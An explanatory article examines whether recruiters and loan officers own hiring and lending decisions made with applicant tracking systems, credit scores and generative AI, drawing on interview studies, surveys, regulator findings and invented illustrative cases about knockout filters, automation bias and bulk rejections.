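# Recruiters' and credit officers' ownership of decisions made with algorithmic screening and scoring

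## Hiring and lending decisions that begin with a score

Recruiters find and screen job applicants for employers. Credit officers assess people and businesses that want to borrow. In both jobs, software often processes an application before a person does. An employer's applicant tracking system (ATS) receives and stores job applications, and it can filter, rank or reject them using rules or models. A lender looks up or calculates a credit score, a number that ranks borrowers by their estimated risk of not repaying, and normally refuses applicants who score below a cutoff.

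Staff who use these tools still make the phone calls and, in many cases, hold the formal power to decide. It is less clear whether they regard the resulting rejections as their own decisions. A recruiter who never saw an application can reasonably say that she didn't reject it, but the applicant may think she did, because the rejection email has the recruiter's name at the bottom.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 944,300 human resources specialists, including recruiters, in 2024 (*Human Resources Specialists*, August 2025). It counted 283,000 loan officers in 2025 (*Loan Officers*, August 2026).

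### From job design to offer

*Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of American recruiters, divides hiring into five stages: job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and the offer. The hiring manager, typically someone with a vacancy to fill, defines the job at the start and may pick the new employee at the end. The recruiter does much of the work in between. She advertises the post or approaches people directly, compares applications with the requirements, and invites some applicants to interview. Some recruiters work in the employer's human resources (HR) department and others for outside agencies. Sometimes the hiring manager does the recruiting too.

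Where the recruiter and the manager have separate roles, the recruiter can reject an applicant but often can't hire one without the manager. As a result, many of the decisions she makes alone are rejections.

Most of the sorting software is used at the screening stage. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a typical sequence. The software first extracts structured information from the text of the résumé and the job description. It then turns both into vectors, long lists of numbers that a computer can compare, and scores how close the two vectors are. One common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Some systems instead ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for a recommendation. The software ranks applicants by score and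 produces a shortlist, and an HR professional makes the final decision.

That last step formally keeps a human in charge, but the professional is choosing among the candidates that the scoring step put in front of her. A single answer to a knockout question, about a license or a work permit for instance, can remove a candidate regardless of the rest of the application. Software can also affect the result before anyone applies. Some of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used generative AI to draft job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, so it helped set the standard as well as measure people against it.

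### From application to approval or refusal

Lending spreads the work over more job titles, and the titles are a poor guide to who decides.

Loan interviewers and clerks collect the applicant's details, check them and pass the file on, according to My Next Move's *Loan Interviewers & Clerks*, a US careers guide. Another task list for the same job, *Loan Interviewers and Clerks*, includes telling customers whether the lender has accepted or rejected their application. So the person who tells an applicant about a rejection may have a job that doesn't include making that decision.

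Loan officers have more authority, though how much varies. Most US lenders use underwriting software that evaluates the applicant's finances and returns a recommendation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, officers consider both the software's output and their own evaluation before making a final decision. For simple consumer loans, the software may do all of the underwriting, and the officer only guides the applicant through the process. At some lenders, usually small banks and credit unions, officers still do the underwriting themselves. At others, specialists called loan underwriters verify the financial information, run the software and judge whether the client is creditworthy.

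Loan officers also approve loans only within specified limits and refer anything outside those limits to management, according to *Loan Officers* in the US occupational database O*NET OnLine. When the database's surveyors asked how much freedom they had to make decisions, 49% answered "a lot of freedom". That figure is hard to interpret because the category combines commercial lenders, underwriters, payday loan officers and collection analysts.

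*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), which reports interviews by HIIG, a research institute on the internet and society, gives a clearer picture of the sequence in Germany. A credit bureau or similar firm supplies a score, which the bank feeds into its own model to calculate the risk of default. If the risk falls in a range the bank has set in advance, the system approves or rejects the application at once. Only the unclear cases go to a risk analyst for manual review. Front-desk staff can see the score but have no authority over the clear cases, which they see as a green or red light.

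Most of these German systems ran on fixed if-then rules, and adaptive AI was not yet widely used for credit assessment. But some bank employees told the HIIG researchers that they didn't know which kind they were using. The researchers also concluded that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the process. This complicates any simple account of ownership, because it is hard to call a decision one's own without knowing how it was made.

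### Four meanings of ownership

To own a decision, in the ordinary sense, is to feel responsible for it, answer for it, and act as if its outcome depends on one's judgment. A person who reads a file and decides alone usually does all three. When the work passes through several people and a piece of software, a person may do some of these without the others.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed four meanings of "responsibility" in 1968: the duties of a role, causing an outcome, having the capacity to act responsibly, and being liable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reworked the list for AI. They distinguish culpability, which means deserving blame for a wrong, from accountability, which in its everyday moral form is the milder expectation that people can explain what they did when asked. A recruiter may therefore owe an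 applicant an explanation even if nobody did anything wrong.

For scored decisions it helps to keep four things separate: control over the outcome, felt responsibility, answerability and legal liability.

Control, the ability to change what happens to a particular applicant, is easily confused with authority. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, defines authority as permission to commit an organization and notes that people can authorize a decision without examining the material it rests on. A manager who approves a shortlist of five has authority over the hire but no practical control over what happens to the sixth candidate, whose name she never saw.

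Felt responsibility is the professional's own sense of being responsible, regardless of the law or the employer's view. It is the hardest of the four to observe because it is a state of mind.

Answerability is the expectation that someone will explain and defend the decision to an applicant, a manager, a regulator or a court. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats answering as giving the reasons one takes to justify the decision, and blame as appropriate only if that answer fails. By that definition, reading a rule aloud to a rejected applicant may not count as an answer unless the speaker can also say why the rule is a good one.

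The party legally liable for a decision is the one that must pay or change its conduct if the decision was unlawful. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) recounts a case against the company iTutorGroup. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, alleged that software at the company automatically rejected older applicants. The case ended in a settlement.

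### Two invented cases

Amira applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The online form asks whether she holds a certain certificate. She has passed the exam but won't receive the certificate for three weeks, so she truthfully answers no, and the applicant tracking system rejects her within a minute. Months earlier, the hiring manager had listed the certificate as essential, and an HR administrator had set the form to reject anyone who answered no. Tom, the recruiter, never sees her application, but the rejection email goes out under his name. Amira writes back to ask why she was rejected.

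The manager and the administrator controlled this outcome, but neither knows that Amira exists, and Tom has to answer her. If the requirement discriminates unlawfully, a claim would normally be made against the employer first. Quite possibly nobody feels responsible, since the manager described a job, the administrator carried out a request, and Tom didn't decide anything.

Luis wants a car loan so that he can get to a new job. His score is 636 and the bank's cutoff is 640. Helen, the loan officer at his branch, has read his signed employment contract and knows the job will raise his income by a third. This is soft information, which a loan officer learns about a borrower but the score does not record. Bank policy does not let her make an override, a decision that goes against the score. She had also told Luis to apply right away. If he had waited a week, his score would have included a credit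 card payment. She phones him with the refusal and feels bad about it for days.

In this case, the risk department at head office controlled the decision because it set the cutoff. Helen feels responsible for the decision, and she has to face Luis. US law also requires the bank to send him an adverse action notice that either gives its main reasons for refusing credit or tells him he has the right to ask for them. The bank would probably be the defendant if the refusal were unlawful.

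Small changes to the facts can change who has control. Suppose Helen could have overridden the score but chose not to. She then partly controls the decision on Luis's loan, while the bank's legal position is much the same. Or suppose Tom can open the folder of rejected applications but never does. He could have rescued Amira's application, so in one sense he had control, though he would hardly describe it that way.

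In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied accidents in complex automated systems and the press coverage that followed, and described how a person can be held responsible for what a system did despite having had little control over it. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Tom is in some danger of becoming one if Amira's complaint goes public. But the concept doesn't cover situations where no one is held responsible, which could also happen in Amira's case.

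### Automation bias

Tom's unopened folder may be a sign of automation bias, which means accepting a system's recommendation without checking it. Many researchers use a formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 hiring study, quotes it and describes the two errors it covers. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a recruiter overlooks a strong candidate whom the software ranked low. In a commission error, they follow a wrong recommendation, for instance by interviewing a poor candidate from the top of the list.

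*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a form that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias. The size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Helen checked, disagreed and had no power to act on her disagreement, so her case does not involve automation bias. Even Tom's case is debatable, because checking a filter that is nearly always right may not be worth an hour of his day. Agreement with a system is not evidence of bias either, since someone who examines a file carefully can reach the same decision as someone who never opens it.

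### What interviews, experiments and records can show

Interviews are the most direct way to study felt responsibility, because the researcher can ask about it, but the answers are easily distorted. Surati and colleagues spoke with 22 recruiting professionals for about an hour each between September and December 2025. They found 19 of the 22 by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn, so those who took part may be unusual. Participants described their use of AI from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. The researchers also worried that people would describe whatever use of AI sounded ethical, so they worded some questions to make frank answers easier. Even an honest interviewee can report only what she believes about her own work. Many participants said they were in control of hiring decisions, but some of them also described passing along AI output with little checking.

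In an experiment reported in *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to preselect job applicants using an AI dashboard. Some received only general information, some a warning that the system could make errors, and some a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. The warning led to more checking, but to the researchers' surprise the reminder did not. The result leaves open whether feeling responsible makes a difference, since telling people that they are responsible is not the same as making them feel it, and no real applicant could lose a job in the experiment.

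Evidence is mixed on whether professionals are less prone to automation bias than other participants. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online piece workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, while all four of the others had used experts on tasks that fitted their work. However, in a larger European Commission experiment, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one programmed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The experiment provides strong evidence about what professionals do with advice, but little about whether they felt that the resulting decisions were theirs.

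Records come from work with real money and real customers, and staff don't produce them to impress an interviewer. A lender's files can show how often staff overrode the score, or how often an officer changed an applicant's details and ran the score again until it cleared the cutoff. But files seldom record motives. An officer may push a loan through because she believes in the borrower, or because she earns a commission on each loan, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports some officers do. A file with no override is even harder to interpret, because the officer may have agreed with the score, ignored the case, or lacked permission to override it. Records are the best evidence of felt responsibility when staff went to some trouble over an applicant and stood to gain nothing from it.

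## How applicant tracking systems reject candidates and whom recruiters name as responsible

An applicant can fail in an applicant tracking system (ATS) by giving the wrong answer to a knockout question, missing a minimum requirement, not appearing in a keyword search or ranking far down a list. The rejection email may be sent in bulk weeks later. In each case, somebody set a rule, somebody may have seen the application and somebody may have clicked to reject it, and these are often different people.

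### From knockout question to bulk rejection

The hiring manager usually supplies the requirement behind a knockout question, and someone in HR chooses what happens to applicants who answer wrong. Enhancv's *Does the ATS Reject Your Resume?*, which reports interviews with 25 US recruiters in September and October 2025, explains that employers can send those applicants to a person for review or switch on a setting that rejects them automatically, without anyone seeing the application. Of the 25 recruiters, 84% relied on knockout questions. Vickie Marandina, a vice president of human resources, estimated that one question about US residence and visa sponsorship removed about 30% of applicants for the technical jobs she was filling.

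The recruiter handling a vacancy may not have the authority to make exceptions. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) distinguishes judging whether a candidate meets a rule from having the authority to waive it. In its example, an ordinary recruiter can only assess candidates, while an HR administrator can also grant exceptions. If Amira, the payroll applicant whose certificate was three weeks away, had phoned Tom the same day, he might have agreed with her and still had to ask someone else to grant the exception.

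A minimum requirement works much like a knockout question, except that the software has to find the answer in the résumé. Two of Enhancv's recruiters had systems that rejected people this way. Enhancv's examples are rules that reject anyone whose résumé matches the job by less than 75%, or who shows fewer than seven of ten required skills. It's harder to say who wrote the first kind of rule, because someone at the employer picked the 75% threshold but the vendor's model determines what counts as a 75% match.

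A recruiter who searches applications by keyword sets the rule herself, though she may not think of it as a rule. The search returns the applications that contain her keywords. The others stay in the database, and nobody has rejected them yet. A practitioner quoted in Rady School of Management's *What is an applicant tracking system?* (2022) had never seen a system throw out résumés for lacking the right words, though many job seekers believe this happens. According to the same guide, some systems can rank résumés by keyword.

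The vendor builds the scoring model behind a ranked list, the job description supplies the standard, and the recruiter decides when to stop reading. The order may also involve no AI. About half of Enhancv's recruiters said that applying early improves a candidate's chances, because they read applications as they arrive. Stan, an HR professional in New York, described stopping after a few days if a job drew 500 or 1,000 applications. A recruiter in consumer goods said that if the first 300 included strong candidates, interviews would probably start before anyone looked at the rest.

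Once someone accepts the job, the recruiter rejects the remaining candidates in bulk by selecting every open application and sending a standard email. She has personally rejected all of these people, though she may not have looked at any of their applications.

### A thousand applications for one payroll job

Suppose that 1,000 people applied for the job Amira wanted (the numbers here are invented). Two knockout questions, about the certificate and the right to work, remove 220 people, including Amira. The software then removes another 130 for lacking two years of payroll experience, a requirement left over from an old posting.

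That leaves Tom with 650 applications. He searches for the name of the company's payroll program and gets 240 results, which the system ranks by match score. He opens the first 60, rejects 45 after reading them and phones the other 15. Five go on to the hiring manager, who picks one. Tom then selects the 590 applications he never opened and rejects them all with the same email.

| Where the applicant failed | Rejected | Who set the rule | Who saw the application | Who pressed the button |
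|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout questions | 220 | Hiring manager and HR administrator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Minimum experience | 130 | A former manager | Nobody | Nobody |
| Keyword search | 410 | Tom | Nobody | Tom, in bulk |
| Lower part of the ranked list | 180 | Vendor, hiring manager and Tom | Nobody | Tom, in bulk |
| Reading | 45 | Hiring manager and Tom | Tom | Tom |
| Phone call | 10 | Hiring manager and Tom | Tom | Tom |
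| Final interview | 4 | Hiring manager | Tom and hiring manager | Tom |

Tom pressed the button for 649 of the 999 rejections, or 65%. He could truthfully tell a researcher that people make most of the rejections at his company, even though nobody read 940 of the rejected applications.

A company can also easily change its share of automatic rejections with little effect on anything else. If this company switched off the experience rule, the 130 people it removes would go to Tom instead. Few of them would match his search or rank near the top, so he would read hardly any of their applications, and most would get the same rejection email a few weeks later. Automatic rejections would still fall from 35% to 22% of the total.

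### "Hidden Workers"

The best-known figures on people lost to such filters are almost seven years old. They come from *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a joint study by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture of why employers complained of worker shortages while millions of people couldn't get enough work. A survey firm questioned 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020, and 8,720 workers in the same countries in May and June. About half of the workers were "hidden workers", meaning people who were short of hours, had been unemployed for a long time, or had stopped looking but would work in the right circumstances. The rest were former hidden workers who had since found jobs. Harvard Business School funded the study, Accenture contributed its expertise for free, and Fuller is a paid member of an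 Accenture program.

The researchers asked employers which criteria their recruitment systems used to filter or rank applicants, including academic results, licenses, years of experience, criminal records and work permits. The finding that drew the most attention was that 48% of employers filtered out applicants for low- and middle-skills jobs who had been out of work for more than six months. Such a filter treats a gap caused by a difficult pregnancy or a spouse's military posting the same as any other.

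Fuller later told Communications of the ACM, for its article *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face*, that half of US employers would automatically exclude someone with a gap that long. The published results for the three countries together suggest a lower figure. Only 63% of the employers had a recruitment management system. Of those, 94% used it to filter or rank middle-skills applicants, and only this group answered the question about criteria. Multiplying these two percentages by the share of that group that excluded people for such a gap gives about 28% of all the employers surveyed, which still means that a great many applicants were never seen by a recruiter.

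In the other famous result, 94% of employers said their hiring system filtered out people who could do middle-skills jobs but didn't fit the exact criteria, and 88% said the same for high-skills jobs. Again, only employers with a recruitment management system answered. These figures include the quarter to a third who answered "sometimes", which is a small admission because any filter will sometimes remove someone who could have done the work. It is more striking that a little over a third answered "often" for each type of job.

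These respondents were chief executives, heads of HR, diversity leads and other senior managers. Few of them would have personally rejected an applicant for a middle-skills job. The survey is decent evidence that senior people distrusted their own filters in early 2020, but it can't show whether recruiters felt responsible for the results. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment with 1,919 US job seekers, still cites the survey for how widely employers filter.

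### Newer surveys and their sponsors

Recruiters also express doubts in more recent surveys, though nearly all the sponsors sell something to employers or job seekers. Greenhouse, which makes an ATS, surveyed 665 US recruiters and hiring managers for *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). Only 21% of the recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified candidates, and 8% had no idea what the algorithms prioritized. IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren't filtering out good IT candidates* attributed the 21% figure to a 2026 report in November 2026, but the sample is the same.

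In Britain, the job site CV-Library surveyed nearly 500 recruiters and 1,100 candidates, according to the trade outlet FMJ. HRreview's *AI hiring tools 'risk filtering out top talent' as recruiters raise concerns* reports that 27% of the recruiters said strong applications were lost before the interview stage. *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* reports on a March 2026 US survey by the résumé-software company MyPerfectResume, in which 47% of 1,000 HR employees said AI may have filtered out candidates they would have advanced.

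Recruiters learn about a wrongly rejected applicant only if someone reviews the rejections or the applicant turns up some other way. Patrice Williams-Lindo, a workforce consultant whom IT Brew interviewed, considers a continuous audit of rejections essential. Without one, these percentages measure only what recruiters suspect. The questions also let recruiters criticize the tool without acknowledging their own part, since they can agree that AI may have removed good people without admitting that they turned anyone away themselves.

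Many candidates believe that no human reviewed their applications. Workplace Journal's *Majority of jobseekers believe AI is unfairly filtering out candidates* (2026) reports that 53% in the CV-Library survey thought AI had rejected them without a human check. Enhancv's *AI Hiring in 2026* (2026) found that half of US job seekers had been rejected without a word in the past year, and 64% of them suspected that an algorithm had made the decision.

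Greenhouse surveyed 2,832 active job seekers in 2026, and 81% of those in the US and 86% of those in Germany said an employer had rejected them in the past year without a single conversation, according to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026). These figures don't show how many applications went unread, because an employer can read an application carefully and still not call, and the candidate can't tell the difference. About half of the respondents (52%) wanted the law to require human review before a rejection where employers use AI in interviews.

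### The dispute over whether the ATS rejects anyone

Of Enhancv's 25 recruiters, 23 said their systems never automatically reject a résumé for its content or design. "The only way to reject is manually on our end," said Gabriella Solis, who works in real estate. But 65% of the HR employees in MyPerfectResume's survey said AI automatically rejects applicants before a person sees them, and 14% said it rejects more than half of them.

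The two companies were probably counting different things. Enhancv left knockout questions out of its count of automatic rejections, and MyPerfectResume's published results don't separate them from other kinds of AI screening. An HR employee who thinks of the application form as part of "the AI" could answer yes to one company and no to the other. Neither source is ideal, because twenty-five interviews can't establish a national rate, the people in an online panel may not know how their own ATS works, and both companies sell résumé software.

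Some recruiters contradict Enhancv's majority. At a webinar reported by SHRM, the US association for HR professionals, recruiting staff from the law firm Covington & Burling and the accounting firm PwC warned that AI in an applicant tracking system can reject résumés. Automatic rejection based on eligibility questions seems common. Rejection based on a match score also seems to happen, but apparently nobody has measured well how often.

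Recruiters who defend the software also argue that it only carries out rules people chose. Reggie Martin, a recruiter in Los Angeles, told Enhancv that the ATS rejects only people who don't meet the requirements of the position. Fuller similarly told Communications of the ACM that "code just does what it's asked to". But Fuller blames the companies that order the software for demanding maximum efficiency, and thinks vendors should warn them about the strong candidates they will lose. So the argument can be correct without the recruiter being responsible, since the people who chose the rules may work in other departments.

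Critics reply that there is no real distinction between sorting and rejecting. College Recruiter, a job board, wrote in its May 2026 post *Stop gaslighting job seekers* that "ranking is rejection". If the software places someone at the bottom of 500 applicants and the recruiter reads the top 20, the post argues, the software rejected that person, even though a human could have scrolled down.

This goes slightly too far, because Tom did control how far down the list he read. The software put 180 people in the lower part of the list, but he chose to stop at 60, and on a quieter day he might have read 100. Still, he had no opinion about the person in sixty-first place, so it would be odd to say that he judged her unsuitable.

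Many rules are old, which is a bigger problem for the claim that people chose them. In *Hidden Workers*, 72% of employers said they reused an existing posting for middle-skills jobs or changed it only slightly, and 8% said they wrote a new one. Requirements accumulate with each round of hiring, which Fuller and colleagues compare to the rings of a tree trunk. Fuller told Communications of the ACM that some advertisements for retail clerks had come to list an average of 30 skills.

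Tom's experience rule is a small example of this. The person who chose it left years ago, and nobody remembers why they required two years instead of one. If a rejected applicant asked Tom to defend the rule, he could say only that it was in the system. Defaults are worse, because an employer can adopt one without anyone there deciding on it. This happens if a vendor delivers the product with applicants sorted by match score and the employer leaves the setting alone. In both cases someone is causally responsible for the rule, but nobody can answer for it.

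The UK data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that employers misjudge how much their systems decide. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. *Algorithms in the hiring room*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that most of them believed their tools only supported decisions. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, concluded that many employers using automation in recruitment were likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO will treat a decision as automated if the person reviewing it can't genuinely influence the outcome, according to another law firm, Kingsley Napley.

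The ICO looked at only thirty-odd employers, and it was checking compliance with data protection law, not asking staff how they felt. Still, its finding is a reason not to take employers' descriptions of their own systems at face value. It also raises a question about Tom's review. He could have opened any of the 590 applications and influenced the outcome, but he clicked once without reading them, which looks very much like a token review. In the US, the courts have also had to consider the software company's part, because a rejected applicant sued the vendor in *Mobley v. Workday*.

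*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened. Of the people who applied to 10 positions, 4% were recommended for rejection from all 10, which is more than chance would produce. No single employer could see this pattern. Each recruiter saw at most one of an applicant's recommendations, so she could take responsibility for her part in the outcome but not for the repeated rejection recommendations.

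### How recruiters explain their own rejections

Evidence on whom recruiters hold responsible for rejections made with applicant tracking systems is thin. Academic interviews with recruiters have mostly covered related subjects. *Finding the Magic Sauce* (2023) reports what recruiters and job seekers said about bias and automated tools. *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, by Sheard, draws on interviews with Australian recruiters, AI developers and career consultants to study the risk of discrimination. Surati and colleagues recorded claims of control, but over generative AI. Enhancv's interviews come closest to asking recruiters to account for rejections, but they were mainly about how the software behaved, and any comments on responsibility were incidental.

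Some recruiters say that they reject candidates themselves. Charkin Whitehead of Allegis Global Solutions said of moving candidates to "rejected" that "we have to go in and do it". Others point to the number of applications. Marandina said she hated to admit that she reviewed résumés first come, first served, and explained that she didn't have time to read so many. Axios, citing the recruiting firm Ashby, put the number of applications per hire in August 2026 at roughly 291, up from about 100 in early 2021. Marandina seems to feel responsible, since people rarely hate to admit things that they consider someone else's doing. But she attributes the outcome to the number of applications and doesn't claim to have judged the applicants.

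Recruiters seem to use more distant language when they describe knockout questions. Kristin Palumbo, a senior recruiter in educational publishing, told Enhancv that "we'll say, 'Do you have a bachelor's degree?'" and that applicants without one "would be automatically knocked out of the process". She says that her employer asks the question, but she doesn't say who rejects the applicants. One sentence from one interview is weak evidence, but her wording fits the process, because those applicants have been removed by the time she looks at the applications.

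Erin Bortz, who manages corporate recruiting at the cybersecurity company Huntress, told IT Brew in November 2026, "We should be owning the ultimate decision that affects a candidate." Her team receives between 600 and more than 2,000 applications per job and has used an AI tool called Endorsed to review them since September 2025. Bortz described checking whether the tool had picked sensible criteria from the job description, adding others where it hadn't, and reviewing the new results. This gives her some control over the screening criteria as well as the shortlist.

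A recruiting manager speaking on the record to a trade publication has good reason to say this, and "should" describes a standard that recruiters may not meet on a busy day. She also said that recruiters are "ultimately responsible for the folks that are coming through" and for knowing the outcome of the tool. The quoted phrase covers only applicants who advance, and when one job draws 2,000 applications, most do not.

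## Why recruiters say they remain in control of AI-assisted shortlists

Erin Bortz said that recruiters should own the final decision. In the most detailed recent study, Surati and colleagues interviewed American recruiting professionals in late 2025, and the participants overwhelmingly reported that they alone already controlled their hiring decisions. Some of what they said about their daily work is hard to reconcile with that claim.

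The researchers required all 22 participants to have used generative AI in hiring, either in their current job or in one they had held within the previous eight months, so the study doesn't cover recruiters who refuse to use it. Participants ranged from a specialist with one year's experience to several directors of recruitment and a chief executive, and they came from eight industries, including healthcare, manufacturing and publishing. Nineteen had answered the researchers' LinkedIn messages, two were referrals and one was an acquaintance.

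### What recruiters claimed and what they did

A talent specialist with 13 years' experience told the interviewers, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" A director of recruitment with 27 years' experience said his company didn't use AI to make any real hiring decisions.

Several participants supported their claims to be in control by describing the AI's work as minor. One recruiter, a year into the job, asked ChatGPT how closely each résumé matched the job description and called the resulting percentage "a helpful tip". Another said that the tool that did her initial screening was "basically like a filter". But a filter determines which candidates reach the recruiter, and she said she didn't need to double-check its selections because she trusted it.

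A senior recruiter with ten years' experience used an AI agent that screened applicants by itself and approved about 15% of them. She said she could "almost blindly" move those people to an interview. She said she still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one" and the bot would do only what she told it.

Her explanation equates responsibility with control. She may feel responsible for the agent's choices, and her employer may well expect her to answer for them, but she can't help an applicant whose file she never opens. Like Bortz, she was talking about the applicants who advanced. The agent presumably held back the other 85%, and Surati and colleagues quote nothing from her about them.

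The wording of the question may account for some of the gap between claims and practice. The question in the interview guide was how much participants felt in control of "the final decision", as opposed to the system guiding or constraining their choices. A recruiter who picks three names from an AI-made list of ten can truthfully say that the final decision was hers. Surati and colleagues were interested in a person's broader capacity to shape how a decision gets made, which they call behavioral agency. By that standard, whoever or whatever produced the list matters as much as the person who picked from it.

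### The "invisible architect"

Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring because it shapes both the criteria and the information people use to decide, without them realizing how much it has influenced them.

Recruiters often use AI from the start, when the job is being defined. The director with 27 years' experience had Google's Gemini transcribe his team's conversations with hiring managers and sort them into themes. The team then used AI to write interview questions and rubrics, the criteria for scoring each candidate. He said they didn't have to do "too much beyond that". Another director described a tool that found patterns among the people his team had talked to and built an ideal profile from them. The job description and interview plan both came from that profile.

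AI also condenses what candidates say. One recruiter used a note-taking tool to summarize each candidate's answers and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The full transcript was available, but he said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to it. If the summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager will probably never know about it.

This can change a result even when a person does all the judging. In an invented example, Tom, the payroll recruiter from the earlier cases, asks a chatbot for an interview rubric and gets seven items, each scored from 1 to 5. The seventh is "experience leading projects", which the job doesn't involve. Tom uses the rubric without reading it closely.

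| | First six items | Seventh item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Dan | 21 | 5 | 26 |

Tom recommends Dan. He gave every mark on both scorecards himself, and he would pass any test of whether a human made the decision. But Priya would have won by three points if the chatbot had stopped at six items.

Something similar happened on the experienced director's team, where recruiters used an AI-generated rubric that nobody had reviewed. The seventh item didn't belong there, and they "didn't notice it" until they wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it. According to Surati and colleagues, the mistake led to inappropriate rankings.

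The case supports their argument, but "invisible" doesn't fully describe it, because the director knew where the item had come from and wanted his staff to look for such things. The director whose tool built ideal profiles also acknowledged its influence, saying "you are going to lean on it" when making decisions. The chief executive, too, knew that AI had changed a hiring outcome. She told the researchers about an applicant she hadn't wanted to hire because someone on her team already knew the woman. ChatGPT put the applicant on the shortlist, and the chief executive hired her after she did well on a take-home assessment.

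It's also unclear how much worse an AI-written rubric is than what it replaces. Employers often reused old job postings long before ChatGPT, and a rubric a former colleague wrote in 2019 can shape a decision just as much as one written by AI. Tom's outdated experience rule didn't involve generative AI. Surati and colleagues show that AI has taken over some of the framing, but not that recruiters used to do it themselves.

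Interviews also can't measure how much the tool changed the outcome. A participant who says she barely edits the AI's summaries may be careless, or the summaries may be good. To find out, a researcher could compare the summaries with the transcripts, or measure how much recruiters change a draft before using it. An employer that keeps its scorecards could recalculate the totals without the AI's items and see how often a different candidate ranks first.

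One finding supports the recruiters' claim that they remain in control. The researchers also examined what the commercial products their participants used could do, and noted that no participant had explicitly mentioned using automatic interview scoring or AI-led interviews. Most participants seem to have kept AI out of the most obvious kind of judging, which helps explain why they felt the judgments were their own.

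### Owning the choices of a tool one has set up

The recruiter who used the agent also argued that it only does what she tells it to. Recruiters say much the same about applicant tracking systems, though other people often wrote the rules. She gave the agent its instructions herself, so the shortlist could be hers, just as a head of department owns the rejections when an assistant follows her orders to discard applications without a nursing license.

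The argument works best for rules that can be read only one way, such as a requirement that applicants have a nursing license. But the same recruiter described telling her bot to summarize a candidate's experience with "enterprise-level clients" and copying the result into the candidate's scorecard. Unless she defined that term, whether a chain of six hospitals counted was left to the model, and she may not know how her instruction was applied.

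She could find out by reading some of the applications that the agent turned down. Li, Lassiter and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice*, similarly suggested that employers using automated assessments could have a person evaluate a random sample of candidates who scored below the threshold. The sample needn't be huge. If the agent is wrong about 5% of the people it rejects, she has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one mistake by reading 20 rejected applications at random, and about a 95% chance by reading 60. She would also need the authority to change the agent's instructions when she finds a mistake.

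Surati and colleagues don't report whether she did any of this. Her claim to own the shortlist may therefore be justified, and "almost blindly" may describe reasonable trust in a system she had tested, or it may mean that she had stopped checking its results. The interview guide included a question about how participants explained their hiring choices to managers and others when AI had played a part, which could have helped to separate these possibilities. But the published findings concentrate on control, adoption and skills, and include little about recruiters' answers to that question.

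### Pressure to use AI

Many participants had little say over whether to use AI. "The company is asking us to use it," said one senior recruiter. Another said using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for the following year, and a leader had told each of them to look for ways to use it more. Others saw colleagues close cases faster with AI. Even the chief executive felt pressure to use AI, because she thought avoiding it would make her company less competitive. When a coworker told her they needed a company ChatGPT account and asked when it would arrive, she wondered whether they really needed one.

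Recruiters said AI had made applying so easy that they received many irrelevant applications, such as one from a salesperson for a content editor's job, and they turned to automated filters to cope. They also became suspicious of résumés that matched the job description too well. One recruiter called bolded words in a résumé a "yellow flag".

A recruiter who is told to use AI loses some control over her work, but she still has some say in how she uses it. The talent specialist who called herself the deciding factor didn't trust AI to screen applicants "at all". Another participant thought there should be no AI in interviews. Even if these recruiters couldn't avoid AI altogether, they kept some choice about where to use it, and they were responsible for those choices.

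Some recruiters reclaimed control by relying more on instinct. They spoke of "vibe checks" and of knowing a company's culture in a way that AI couldn't. Surati and colleagues worry that this brings back the bias that many participants hoped AI would remove. One recruiter worried about her own bias. She said that AI wouldn't judge whether a candidate fitted what the manager was looking for, then added that "my bias is so imbued in all of our hiring". Her remark is among the closest in the study to an expression of felt responsibility, and it concerns work she did without AI.

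### Losing the skill to check

A recruiter can correct an AI tool only if she can recognize a bad answer. Surati and colleagues found signs that some of their participants were losing this ability or never acquiring it, which they call deskilling.

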